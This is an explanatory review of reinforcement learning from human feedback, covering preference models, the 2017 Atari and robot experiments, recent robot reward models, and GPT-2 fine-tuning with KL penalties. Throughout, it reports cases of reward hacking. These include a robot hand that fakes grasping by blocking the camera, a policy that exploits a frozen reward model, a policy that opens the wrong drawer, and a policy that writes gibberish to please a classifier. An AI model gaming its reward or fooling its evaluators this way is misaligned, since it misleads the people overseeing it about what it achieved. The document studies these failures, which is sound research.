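# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from games and text to images and video

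## The parts of the method and the work before 2017

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. People judge samples of the system's output, usually by choosing the better of two. A second network learns to predict those judgements, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to produce outputs that the second network rates highly. Researchers worked out the method on games and simulated robots. It became widely known through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and developers have since applied it to image and video generators.

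*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. Anyone can tell a scrambled egg from a burnt one, but a learning algorithm needs a formula that scores the robot's work from its sensor readings. Rough formulas tend to go wrong. For example, a robot that earns points for stirring can earn them by stirring an empty pan. An algorithm can instead copy a person's movements or infer a goal from them, but this requires someone who can perform the task. Nobody can easily demonstrate walking for a machine with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, though people can much more easily judge how well it walks.

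### Policies, rewards and the loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and the learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a thermostat as an example. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random. Actions that bring the room towards 70°F earn more reward, so over many trials the policy settles on heating when the room is cold. This is easy because a thermometer measures the goal, but no instrument measures whether an answer is helpful or a picture is attractive.

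RLHF puts people where the thermometer was, though at one remove. Its versions share a loop:

1. The policy produces outputs, such as clips of play, answers or images.
2. Labellers, people who judge the outputs, say which they prefer.
3. A fitting algorithm trains a reward model, a network that gives any output a numerical score, to agree with those judgements.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise that score.

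New outputs from the improved policy can then go back to the labellers. Some versions run all four steps at once, and others run them in stages.

Step 3 is needed because people judge outputs slowly. A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged it far too expensive to have a person supply the reward throughout. A reward model can score outputs that nobody looks at, but the policy then learns from a prediction of human judgement. Where the prediction is wrong, training can push the policy towards outputs that score well but that people dislike. Researchers call this failure over-optimisation or reward hacking.

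### From comparisons to scores

Labellers could give marks out of ten. Most versions of RLHF use comparisons instead, which Christiano and colleagues found easier for people in some tasks and just as useful for learning. A comparison contains no number, however, so something has to turn a pile of them into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

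P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the percentage, because the gap stays the same, so a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

The algorithm fits the scores to the labellers' choices by reducing a total penalty over all the comparisons. If the current scores give one output a 73% chance of being chosen, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, when the labeller chose that output, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, when the labeller chose the other.

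The formula implies that odds multiply. If A's score is 1 higher than B's and B's is 2 higher than C's, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for A over B and 7.4 to 1 for B over C, so they must be about 20 to 1 for A over C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the formula. The rule also excludes cycles in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

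Ernst Zermelo published the formula in the late 1920s for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Louis Thurstone's similar 1927 model uses the bell curve, and in practice the two fit data almost identically. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traced his interest to taste tests, where no natural measuring scale exists and the senses tire quickly. One of his data sets holds 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. Tasters chose version 2 over version 1 in 112 of 140 cases, and the fitted model gives 116. In his experience, the model usually fitted food and consumer data well. When it failed, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

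In a smaller example from the 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge preferred diet 1 in only 1 of its 10 comparisons, the second in 7 of 10. When the two judges' results were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like near-indifference, and Bradley attributed the real differences to disagreement between the judges. The pooled scores describe neither judge's preferences, and a single reward model fitted to many labellers pools their judgements in much the same way.

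The method also rests on a larger assumption that a number can capture a preference at all. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace this assumption to Jeremy Bentham's attempt to weigh pleasures and pains. They note that a minority of economists think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people also have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's.

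In 1952, Bradley and Terry estimated one number for each item on a short list. In RLHF, a reward model computes the score from the output itself, so it can score outputs that no labeller has compared. How good those scores are depends on how well the network generalises, which can't be determined with Bradley and Terry's method.

### Text and image generators as policies

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model is therefore a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. As Lambert explains, RLHF for language usually treats the complete answer as one action with one score,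 so the problem is more like a single choice than a long game.

The probabilities first come from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, before any human feedback on its outputs. A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. In an earlier edition of the textbook, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted output, such as questions with good answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate these examples token by token, whereas RLHF works on whole responses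 and also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

Most image generators work by removing noise. To train a diffusion model, a program mixes random noise into real pictures, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, runs the network with the text prompt as a further input, subtracts part of the estimated noise and repeats, often some tens of times. Many versions also add a little fresh noise at each step. The next, slightly cleaner image is then a random draw around a centre that the network computes, so every step has a probability. Denoising is therefore also a policy, whose situation is the noisy image, the prompt and the step number, and whose action is the cleaner image. To train a rectified-flow model, which is closely related, the program draws a straight line between a sample of noise and a real picture, and the network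 learns the direction along it. Generation follows the learned directions from noise to picture. It ordinarily adds no fresh noise, so the same starting noise and prompt always lead to the same picture. A reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a probability for each step cannot be used until randomness is added to the steps.

When a generator gives probabilities to its outputs, the standard measure of how far training has moved it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over all outcomes, weighted by the new probabilities. If a model answered yes or no with 50% probability each before training and answers yes 90% of the time afterward, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the probabilities don't change, it is zero. The divergence is especially large when a very rare output becomes common.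 If yes goes from 1% to 50%, for example, it is about 1.6. In their 2019 work on text, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, using a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, for the old probabilities.

### The work before 2017

Several groups had built parts of the loop years earlier. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had nine people train a program to play Tetris by marking their approval or disapproval as they watched it place pieces. A linear model learned to predict the marks from 22 measurements of the board, such as column heights and the number of holes, and the program put each piece wherever the predicted approval was highest. It did not plan ahead, because Knox and Stone reasoned that a person who judges a move has already considered its consequences.

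By the third game the program cleared about 66 lines on average, while the quickest comparable learner in their survey cleared 5 at that point and needed 120 games to reach 50. But the program also stopped improving early. Most of the labellers gave up by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve its play any further, while the best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

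Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, added a second task, Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to comment on a single action, so the algorithm spread each mark over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. They also suspected that people raise their standards as the program improves, so the same move would earn less praise later. Comparisons probably suffer less from this, since judging which of two attempts is better needs no fixed standard.

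Preference-based reinforcement learning replaced scores with rankings. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by robot swarms, where a designer can see whether the swarm does well but cannot say what each robot should do. Its algorithm shows one new run at a time and learns only whether that run is better or worse than the best so far. It describes a run by the share of time spent in each of several clusters of sensor and motor readings, fits a linear score to the rankings, and uses the remaining uncertainty about that score to choose which policy to show next. On Mountain Car and a simulated problem of cancer drug dosing, the algorithm needed about 15 rankings to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration. A program did all the ranking in place of a human expert, and in the cancer problem it preferred the run that ended with the lower sum of tumour size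 and toxicity.

In 2011, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues instead ranked the actions available in a given state by trying each one and then following the current policy to the end. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, objected that this relied on a known reward function and involved no exchange with an expert. Their own algorithm, from 2012, compared pairs of short clips that began in the same state and were ten steps long in some tasks. It assumed that the labeller preferred the clip closer to what an unknown ideal policy would have done. On Mountain Car, 50 carefully chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 500 random ones. The labeller was again a program, which worked from a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand.

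None of this carried over to large problems. The learned scores and policies mostly relied on a small set of features, and a linear score over 22 board measurements doesn't work when the input is the raw picture on a screen. Christiano and colleagues describe the features in Akrour's work as hand-coded, though in the 2012 paper a clustering algorithm built them. Even there, the score was linear and the tasks were tiny. Experiments with simulated labellers didn't show whether the methods would work despite real people's mistakes. Other experiments used real people, but in some of them the agent learned only while a person was giving feedback, which is impractical for a video game that takes thousands of hours to master. The 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots kept Akrour's basic loop and Wilson's comparisons of short clips, but replaced the linear scores with deep networks.

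## Christiano et al., 2017: Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and the AI laboratory DeepMind, tried the method on seven Atari video games and eight robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each of these standard test problems has its own reward, such as the points in a game or a formula based on a robot's forward speed. The team hid this true reward from the policy and used it only to measure the results. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen and let episodes continue after a robot fell over, because ending them would reveal something about the goal.

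### Three processes at once

The algorithm runs three processes asynchronously. In the first, the policy acts in the game or simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward model's score. The second cuts short clips from this experience and sends them to labellers in pairs. The third keeps refitting the reward model to the labellers' answers. The reward therefore changes while the policy is learning from it, so the team chose algorithms that tolerate a changing reward, using advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots.

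Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and labellers took three to five seconds to answer. Most were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that a labeller could not judge.

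Labellers judge each 25-step Atari clip as a whole, but the reward model scores every step separately. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the sum of these scores as the clip's score, so a single comparison shows only which clip should have the higher total. The model has to learn from many comparisons which steps made the difference. If clips in which the player's ship hits an enemy keep winning, the simplest way to fit the answers is to give high scores to the steps around a hit. The policy thus gets a reward at every step. Adding up the scores also assumes that order doesn't matter, so a fall at the start of a clip lowers the total as much as a fall at the end.

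The team made several additions to this basic scheme. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their rescaled scores. They also assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. If two clips' scores differ by 10, the plain formula gives the wrong choice a probability of 1 in 22,000, so a single slip carries a penalty of about 10 and can shift the scores a lot. With the 10% assumption, the probability of a wrong choice never falls below 5%, and the penalty never exceeds −ln 0.05, or about 3.

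The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips the labeller compares. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, uses each reward model to predict which clip the labeller would prefer, and selects the pairs on which the predictions disagree most. This is meant to avoid using the labeller's time on comparisons that the models can already predict. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation, since disagreement among three networks is only a rough guide to how much a comparison would improve them.

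Labelling starts before the policy has learned anything. In the Atari runs, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons came from a policy that acted at random, and the rest came in more slowly as training went on. The program fitted the Atari reward model only to the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old ones would not outweigh those of the policy's new behaviour.

### How well it worked

To separate the effect of human error from the rest of the method, the team also ran every task with a simulated labeller, a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. In another set of runs, they trained the policy directly on the true reward.

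On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human labels performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as effective as simulated ones to equally effective, depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated labels, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward, probably because the learned reward function also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes the task easier to learn.

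Human labels clearly worked better than simulated ones on Ant, a walking robot. Labellers had instructions to put standing upright first and speed second. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. These comparisons are somewhat uneven, because each human result comes from a single run and the others are averages of five runs. One of the paper's authors did the labelling for two of the eight tasks.

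The Atari games were harder than the simulated robot tasks. With simulated labels, the policy came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, approached it slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never matched it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suspected that human labels fell short because of labelling mistakes, differences between contractors who worked on the same run, and bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow part of the game.

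The clearest failure was Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. With human labels, the policy never learned to finish the first level. The team thought short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

On Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human labels did better than A2C trained on the true score, and about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm. An untrained policy that steers at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the true score gives A2C almost nothing to learn from. Labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy learned from that.

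The method is meant for goals that have no formula, and the team tried three. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. A two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the policy to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. The evidence for these three results is video, and the researchers did the labelling themselves. In a post published with the paper, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they added that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. They also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked, but they found the result much less elegant.

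Labellers saw less than 1% of the policies' interactions with the environment according to one version of the paper, and about 0.1% according to the abstract in the conference proceedings. An Atari run cost roughly $25 in computing and $36 in labour, counting five hours at the US minimum wage. Even free labels would have cut the total by little more than half, so Christiano et al. saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further.

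### Which parts mattered

The team then removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated labels throughout.

Single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand what they were looking at, and beyond that, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team therefore used the shortest clips for which this initial time no longer dominated.

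Comparisons worked better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, even though the simulated labeller could give perfectly accurate scores. Rewards in these tasks varied widely in size, which makes exact values hard to predict, while a comparison requires only the order. In the Atari experiments, the team had reduced every reward to roughly its sign, and neither kind of label was consistently better. The advantage of comparisons therefore depends partly on what people find easy and partly on the scale of the rewards.

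Choosing pairs by disagreement turned out to be the weakest addition. In some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

Continuing to collect labels during training mattered most. When the team collected all the labels at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part led to strange behaviour. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced endless rallies of the same repeated moves. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post on the work, that the policy keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to estimate rewards in situations that nobody has judged. If it overestimates the reward in a situation, the policy learns to seek that situation out. New comparisons would have included the endless rallies, and labellers could have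 marked them down.

OpenAI described a different failure in its post. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model may have predicted the labellers' answers well, but the labellers were mistaken about what had happened, so fresh comparisons from the same viewpoint would only have confirmed the error. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth.

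### Demonstrations and frozen rewards

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed two limits of the 2017 method. A policy that starts at random may never do anything worth preferring, and comparisons give only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. The researchers therefore trained the policy first to imitate a recording of an expert playing, and then to improve through the usual loop of clips, comparisons and predicted reward, with up to 6,800 labels.

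They tested nine games, including three in which a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. The combination beat pure imitation in seven. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, training on comparisons alone made no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The policy also reached superhuman scores on Pong and Enduro, which even perfect imitation of the expert could not have done.

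In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human labels beat simulated ones only on Beamrider and were clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. People were therefore less useful as labellers than the 2017 results on Ant and Enduro might suggest. The labellers tended to prefer clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant this as encouragement, but it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the policy repeated the same fruitless behaviour because that behaviour earned reward. Rewarding progress towards a goal helps only when the policy can't earn the reward without making progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, labellers also punished dying, which doesn't lower the game's own score.

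The paper also contains a cleaner test of over-optimisation than the Pong rallies. Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. Although the reward model had already learned the game, the new policy never did significantly better than the original, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. There, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the new policy found loopholes in a reward model that had been good enough to guide the first one. When labelling continued during training, such drops were only temporary, because labellers saw the new trick and marked it down.

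Ibarz and colleagues also tried choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement, but they dropped the method because it gave no improvement over random choice and slowed the updates.

Both papers relied heavily on simulated labellers that never make mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated labellers with faults. Some gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, some chose partly at random, and some gave the most weight to the end of a clip. They tested a re-implementation of the 2017 method and a successor called PEBBLE, which first lets the policy explore without any reward and later rescores all its old experience whenever the reward model changes. On four simulated robot tasks, both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct and often did poorly when some were wrong. But on a hard walking task, allowing ties and skipped questions worked better than a perfect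 labeller that always picked a side, which supports the 2017 decision to offer labellers both options.

### Real robots in 2026

In 2017 Dario Amodei, a co-author of the paper, said the results were limited to very simple environments. He suggested that people might give richer feedback, for example in language or by pointing to the parts of the screen that showed good behaviour (The Register, *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017). Recent work on physical robots has moved toward richer feedback.

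Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that one overall preference is too ambiguous for a long task. For example, if a robot has to move toast to a plate with a spatula, a labeller might have to choose between an attempt where it uses its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and one where it uses the spatula but drops the toast. In their method, labellers name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two complete attempts on each. For the toast task, labellers made 1,477 comparisons across 295 pairs, using 41 different labels for the criteria. The researchers fit a single reward model, which takes the name of the criterion as an extra input, with the same Bradley-Terry loss as before.

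Torne and colleagues changed the training of the policy more radically. They consider proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used relative of TRPO, too wasteful for a physical robot, which can't collect thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they attach the reward model's scores to each recorded attempt and train the policy to reproduce the actions that go with given scores. At run time, they give the policy high scores as input. Across four real tasks, this method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 trials per method. In one of the simulated tasks, however, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a single overall preference, a difference well within the error bars.

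Reward models can also be trained without comparisons. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had one expert score a robot's peeling from 0 to 9 and label the thickness of the peel every half second. A reward model learned to predict a weighted mix of the two, and a small correction network then learned to imitate the better-scoring actions in the recorded data. Success rose from 60% to 100% on apples and from 80% to 100% on potatoes. Each figure comes from five trials, so the gain could be much smaller. A single person with a written rubric can probably apply a fixed scale more consistently than the 2017 contractors could have.

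A person who takes over from a robot also reveals a preference, without being asked for one. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats such interventions as preference signals during training on three real tasks, one of which is pressing a bell safely from above. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) does something similar on five real tasks, and uses the interventions to locate the part of an attempt that went wrong. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare whole attempts and add a tag, such as safety or smoothness, to explain their choice. The reward learned from these comparisons supplements an ordinary task reward.

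Other researchers have removed most of the human labelling. *SPEAR* (2026) keeps the 2017 loop and the Bradley-Terry fit but gets its comparisons from a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text as input. It selects pairs of clips that this model can probably tell apart. This is a sensible change to the old rule of selecting pairs on which an ensemble disagrees, since an ensemble can disagree simply because a pair is impossible to judge.

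In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one general reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. They built the comparisons automatically, ranking successful attempts above failed ones, videos that match the instruction above videos of another task, and videos played forwards above ones that partly run backwards. The network takes both videos together and predicts which is better, without scoring each one. The reward comes from separate outputs, which estimate the task's progress and whether it has succeeded. The comparisons still improve these estimates because all the outputs share one network. On a real robot arm, training with this reward model raised an existing policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. The same training with another reward model, *RoboReward* (2026), reached 55%. Liang and colleagues found that *RoboReward*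 often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object.

Robometer had a similar fault. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which it failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they trained on the simulator's own record of success instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The results were similar on a physical arm, where policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for policies trained on the simulator's record.

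Robometer gave attempts that opened the right drawer an average score of 0.64 and those that opened the wrong one 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, because most failed without getting far. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores better than the outcomes it can replace, so opening the wrong drawer became more common along with opening the right one, even though it scored lower. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement, whereas the true score in the frozen Atari runs visibly collapsed.

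The repair by Luo and colleagues changes the video being judged, as the white lines did in 2017. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the video again, and used Robometer to score the new version. The wrong drawer therefore appears in its starting position, however far the robot pulled it. Before training, attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.19 on average under the new reward, compared with 0.27 for all attempts. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials on the physical arm and had about the same success rate as before. The repair requires a simulator for training, because an attempt in a real kitchen can't be filmed again with the other objects back in place.

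## Ziegler et al., 2019: text style and summaries

The policies of 2017 started out acting at random. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a policy that could already write, OpenAI's 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2, which had been pretrained on text from the web. The team also worked at OpenAI and included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei from the earlier project.

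Ziegler et al. gave GPT-2 four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a short book excerpt in either a happy or a vividly descriptive way. In the other two, it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from Reddit, where people often end long posts with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). None of these tasks has a built-in score, as a video game does. Researchers often graded summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, but a summary can share many words with a good one and still be false.

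### One judgement for a whole text

In the Atari games, the reward model scored every step. For text, it reads the prompt and the complete answer and gives a single score at the end. Labellers picked the best of four answers, because reading the prompt takes time and a few more answers to the same prompt add little to it. The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to four options:

P(A chosen from A, B, C, D) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C) + exp(r_D))

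Four equal scores give each answer a 25% chance. If A's score is 1 higher than the other three, its chance rises to 48%.

The team had first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the policy changed, much as Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could also pass the quality checks by giving only those ratings.

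The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2 with a new, randomly initialised final layer that outputs one number, so it had already learned a good deal about language before training on any labels. The team rescaled its scores so that GPT-2's own outputs averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. They tried and failed to make the policy and the reward model share one network. The policy trained on 2 million texts, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labelled examples, and repeating those examples often enough to match the policy's training would have caused overfitting.

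Ziegler et al. trained the policy with PPO, a relative of the algorithm that trained the simulated robots in 2017. The policy writes a batch of texts, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the tokens in better-than-expected texts more likely and those in worse-than-expected texts less likely. It goes over each batch several times, four in this case. Once a token's probability has moved a certain distance from where it was when the policy wrote the batch, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. This limits how far one batch can change the policy, but 2 million texts make up thousands of batches, and small changes can add up to a very different model.

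### The KL penalty and the best possible policy

To limit the total change, Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on a modified reward:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the policy gives the whole answer, and ρ is the probability the reference model gives it. β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer is ten times more likely under the policy than under the reference model, the penalty is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the penalty is β times the KL divergence. The idea came from *Sequence Tutor*, in which Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained sequence models on rewards based on music theory while keeping them close to a model trained on data.

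Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three purposes. It keeps the outputs varied. It also keeps the policy's text close to the kind on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it is also part of the goal, because labellers judged only the style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

Ziegler et al. also trained a policy with nothing to keep it near ordinary text, using a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews to supply the reward. Whatever the excerpt, the policy produced strings such as "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated as 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for variety only made the gibberish somewhat more varied, so the policy also needed to stay near ordinary text.

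The modified reward has a convenient property: anyone who knows r and ρ can write down the best policy without any training. For a given prompt, it is

π* = ρ exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write r as β log exp(r/β). The reward R for an answer is then −β log(π / (ρ exp(r/β))), which equals β log Z − β log(π/π*). Averaged over the policy's outputs, this becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The policy can't affect Z, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. So the highest possible average is β log Z, and only π* reaches it.

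Suppose the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β = 1, the first answer keeps its weight of 0.9, and the second gets 0.1 × e², or 0.74. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the second answer a probability of 45%. With β = 0.5, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46, and its probability is 86%.

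With β = 1, a policy that always gave the second answer would get the full reward of 2, but the penalty of ln 10, or 2.30, would bring its total to −0.30. An unchanged policy would have no penalty and a total of 0.20. The best policy gets a reward of 0.90 and a penalty of 0.41, for a total of 0.49.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a way of updating beliefs. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. They argue that without the penalty a policy should collapse onto the single highest-scoring text, or onto a few tied ones, even if the reward model is perfect. People rarely want a language model that can write only one thing, so something like the penalty would still be necessary. They conclude that the method works more because it keeps the policy close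 to a target distribution than because it maximises a reward. In support, they cite a rival technique that also fits a target distribution, without reinforcement learning, and gets comparable results. They admit that their account offers little help in choosing β.

The choice of β matters a lot, because a weak penalty allows much the same collapse. In the example with two answers, β = 0.1 gives the second answer more than 99.9999% of the probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that under common settings the best policy concentrates on few outputs. The formula also implies that two answers with equal scores keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. If the reference model produces one good answer a hundred times as often as another with the same score, the best policy does too.

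Training only approaches this optimum. In the experiment with the sentiment classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward and found that the policy was still well short of it after 2 million texts, though longer training brought it most of the way there. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the formula for this optimum. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes an algorithm for language models that work as agents, which fits the logarithm of the formula by least squares. Its reference model is the version of the policy that generated the data, which is often slightly outdated.

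### Happy and descriptive continuations

For the style tasks, the team first trained GPT-2 further on books. The policy took 32 to 64 tokens as input and generated 24 more. A controller adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per update, to hold the KL divergence near 10 for happy text and 6 for descriptive text. A divergence of 10 means a typical 24-token continuation was about 22,000 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

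Labellers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 human choices to the untuned one in 88% of cases for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. Each figure covers 1,024 excerpts, with three labellers voting on each. Tuning on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. For happy text, labellers also preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the sentiment classifier in 77% of cases. The classifier can tell a good product review from a bad one, but it apparently doesn't capture what makes a passage of fiction happy.

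So few labels probably sufficed because GPT-2 could already write happy prose and only had to do it more often. The samples also suggest that it learned an easy way to do this. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to a police constable at a counter, and in all three of the tuned model's continuations somebody at the counter smiles at them. Smiles satisfy the instructions, which asked for the most positive continuation, not the most interesting one.

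### Summaries that copied

Summaries took far more labels. The main models used 60,000 choices, which the team collected while the policy was training. At first, the results looked very strong. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred them to summaries from a GPT-2 model with supervised fine-tuning on the references, for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles.

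Another comparison showed why these figures were too good. The labellers preferred the even simpler method of copying the first three sentences of the text. They chose it over the trained policy 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news, and over the human references 97% and 89% of the time.

The policy had learned to copy too. It took 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries word for word from the original text, although nothing in the network's design encouraged copying. The table gives the copying rates and the number of summaries that made only supported statements, which the researchers counted by reading 30 summaries per model from each dataset.

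| Model | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The policy copied selectively. On news articles, it began its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative preamble. This selectivity may have little to do with human feedback, since the untuned model also skipped preambles.

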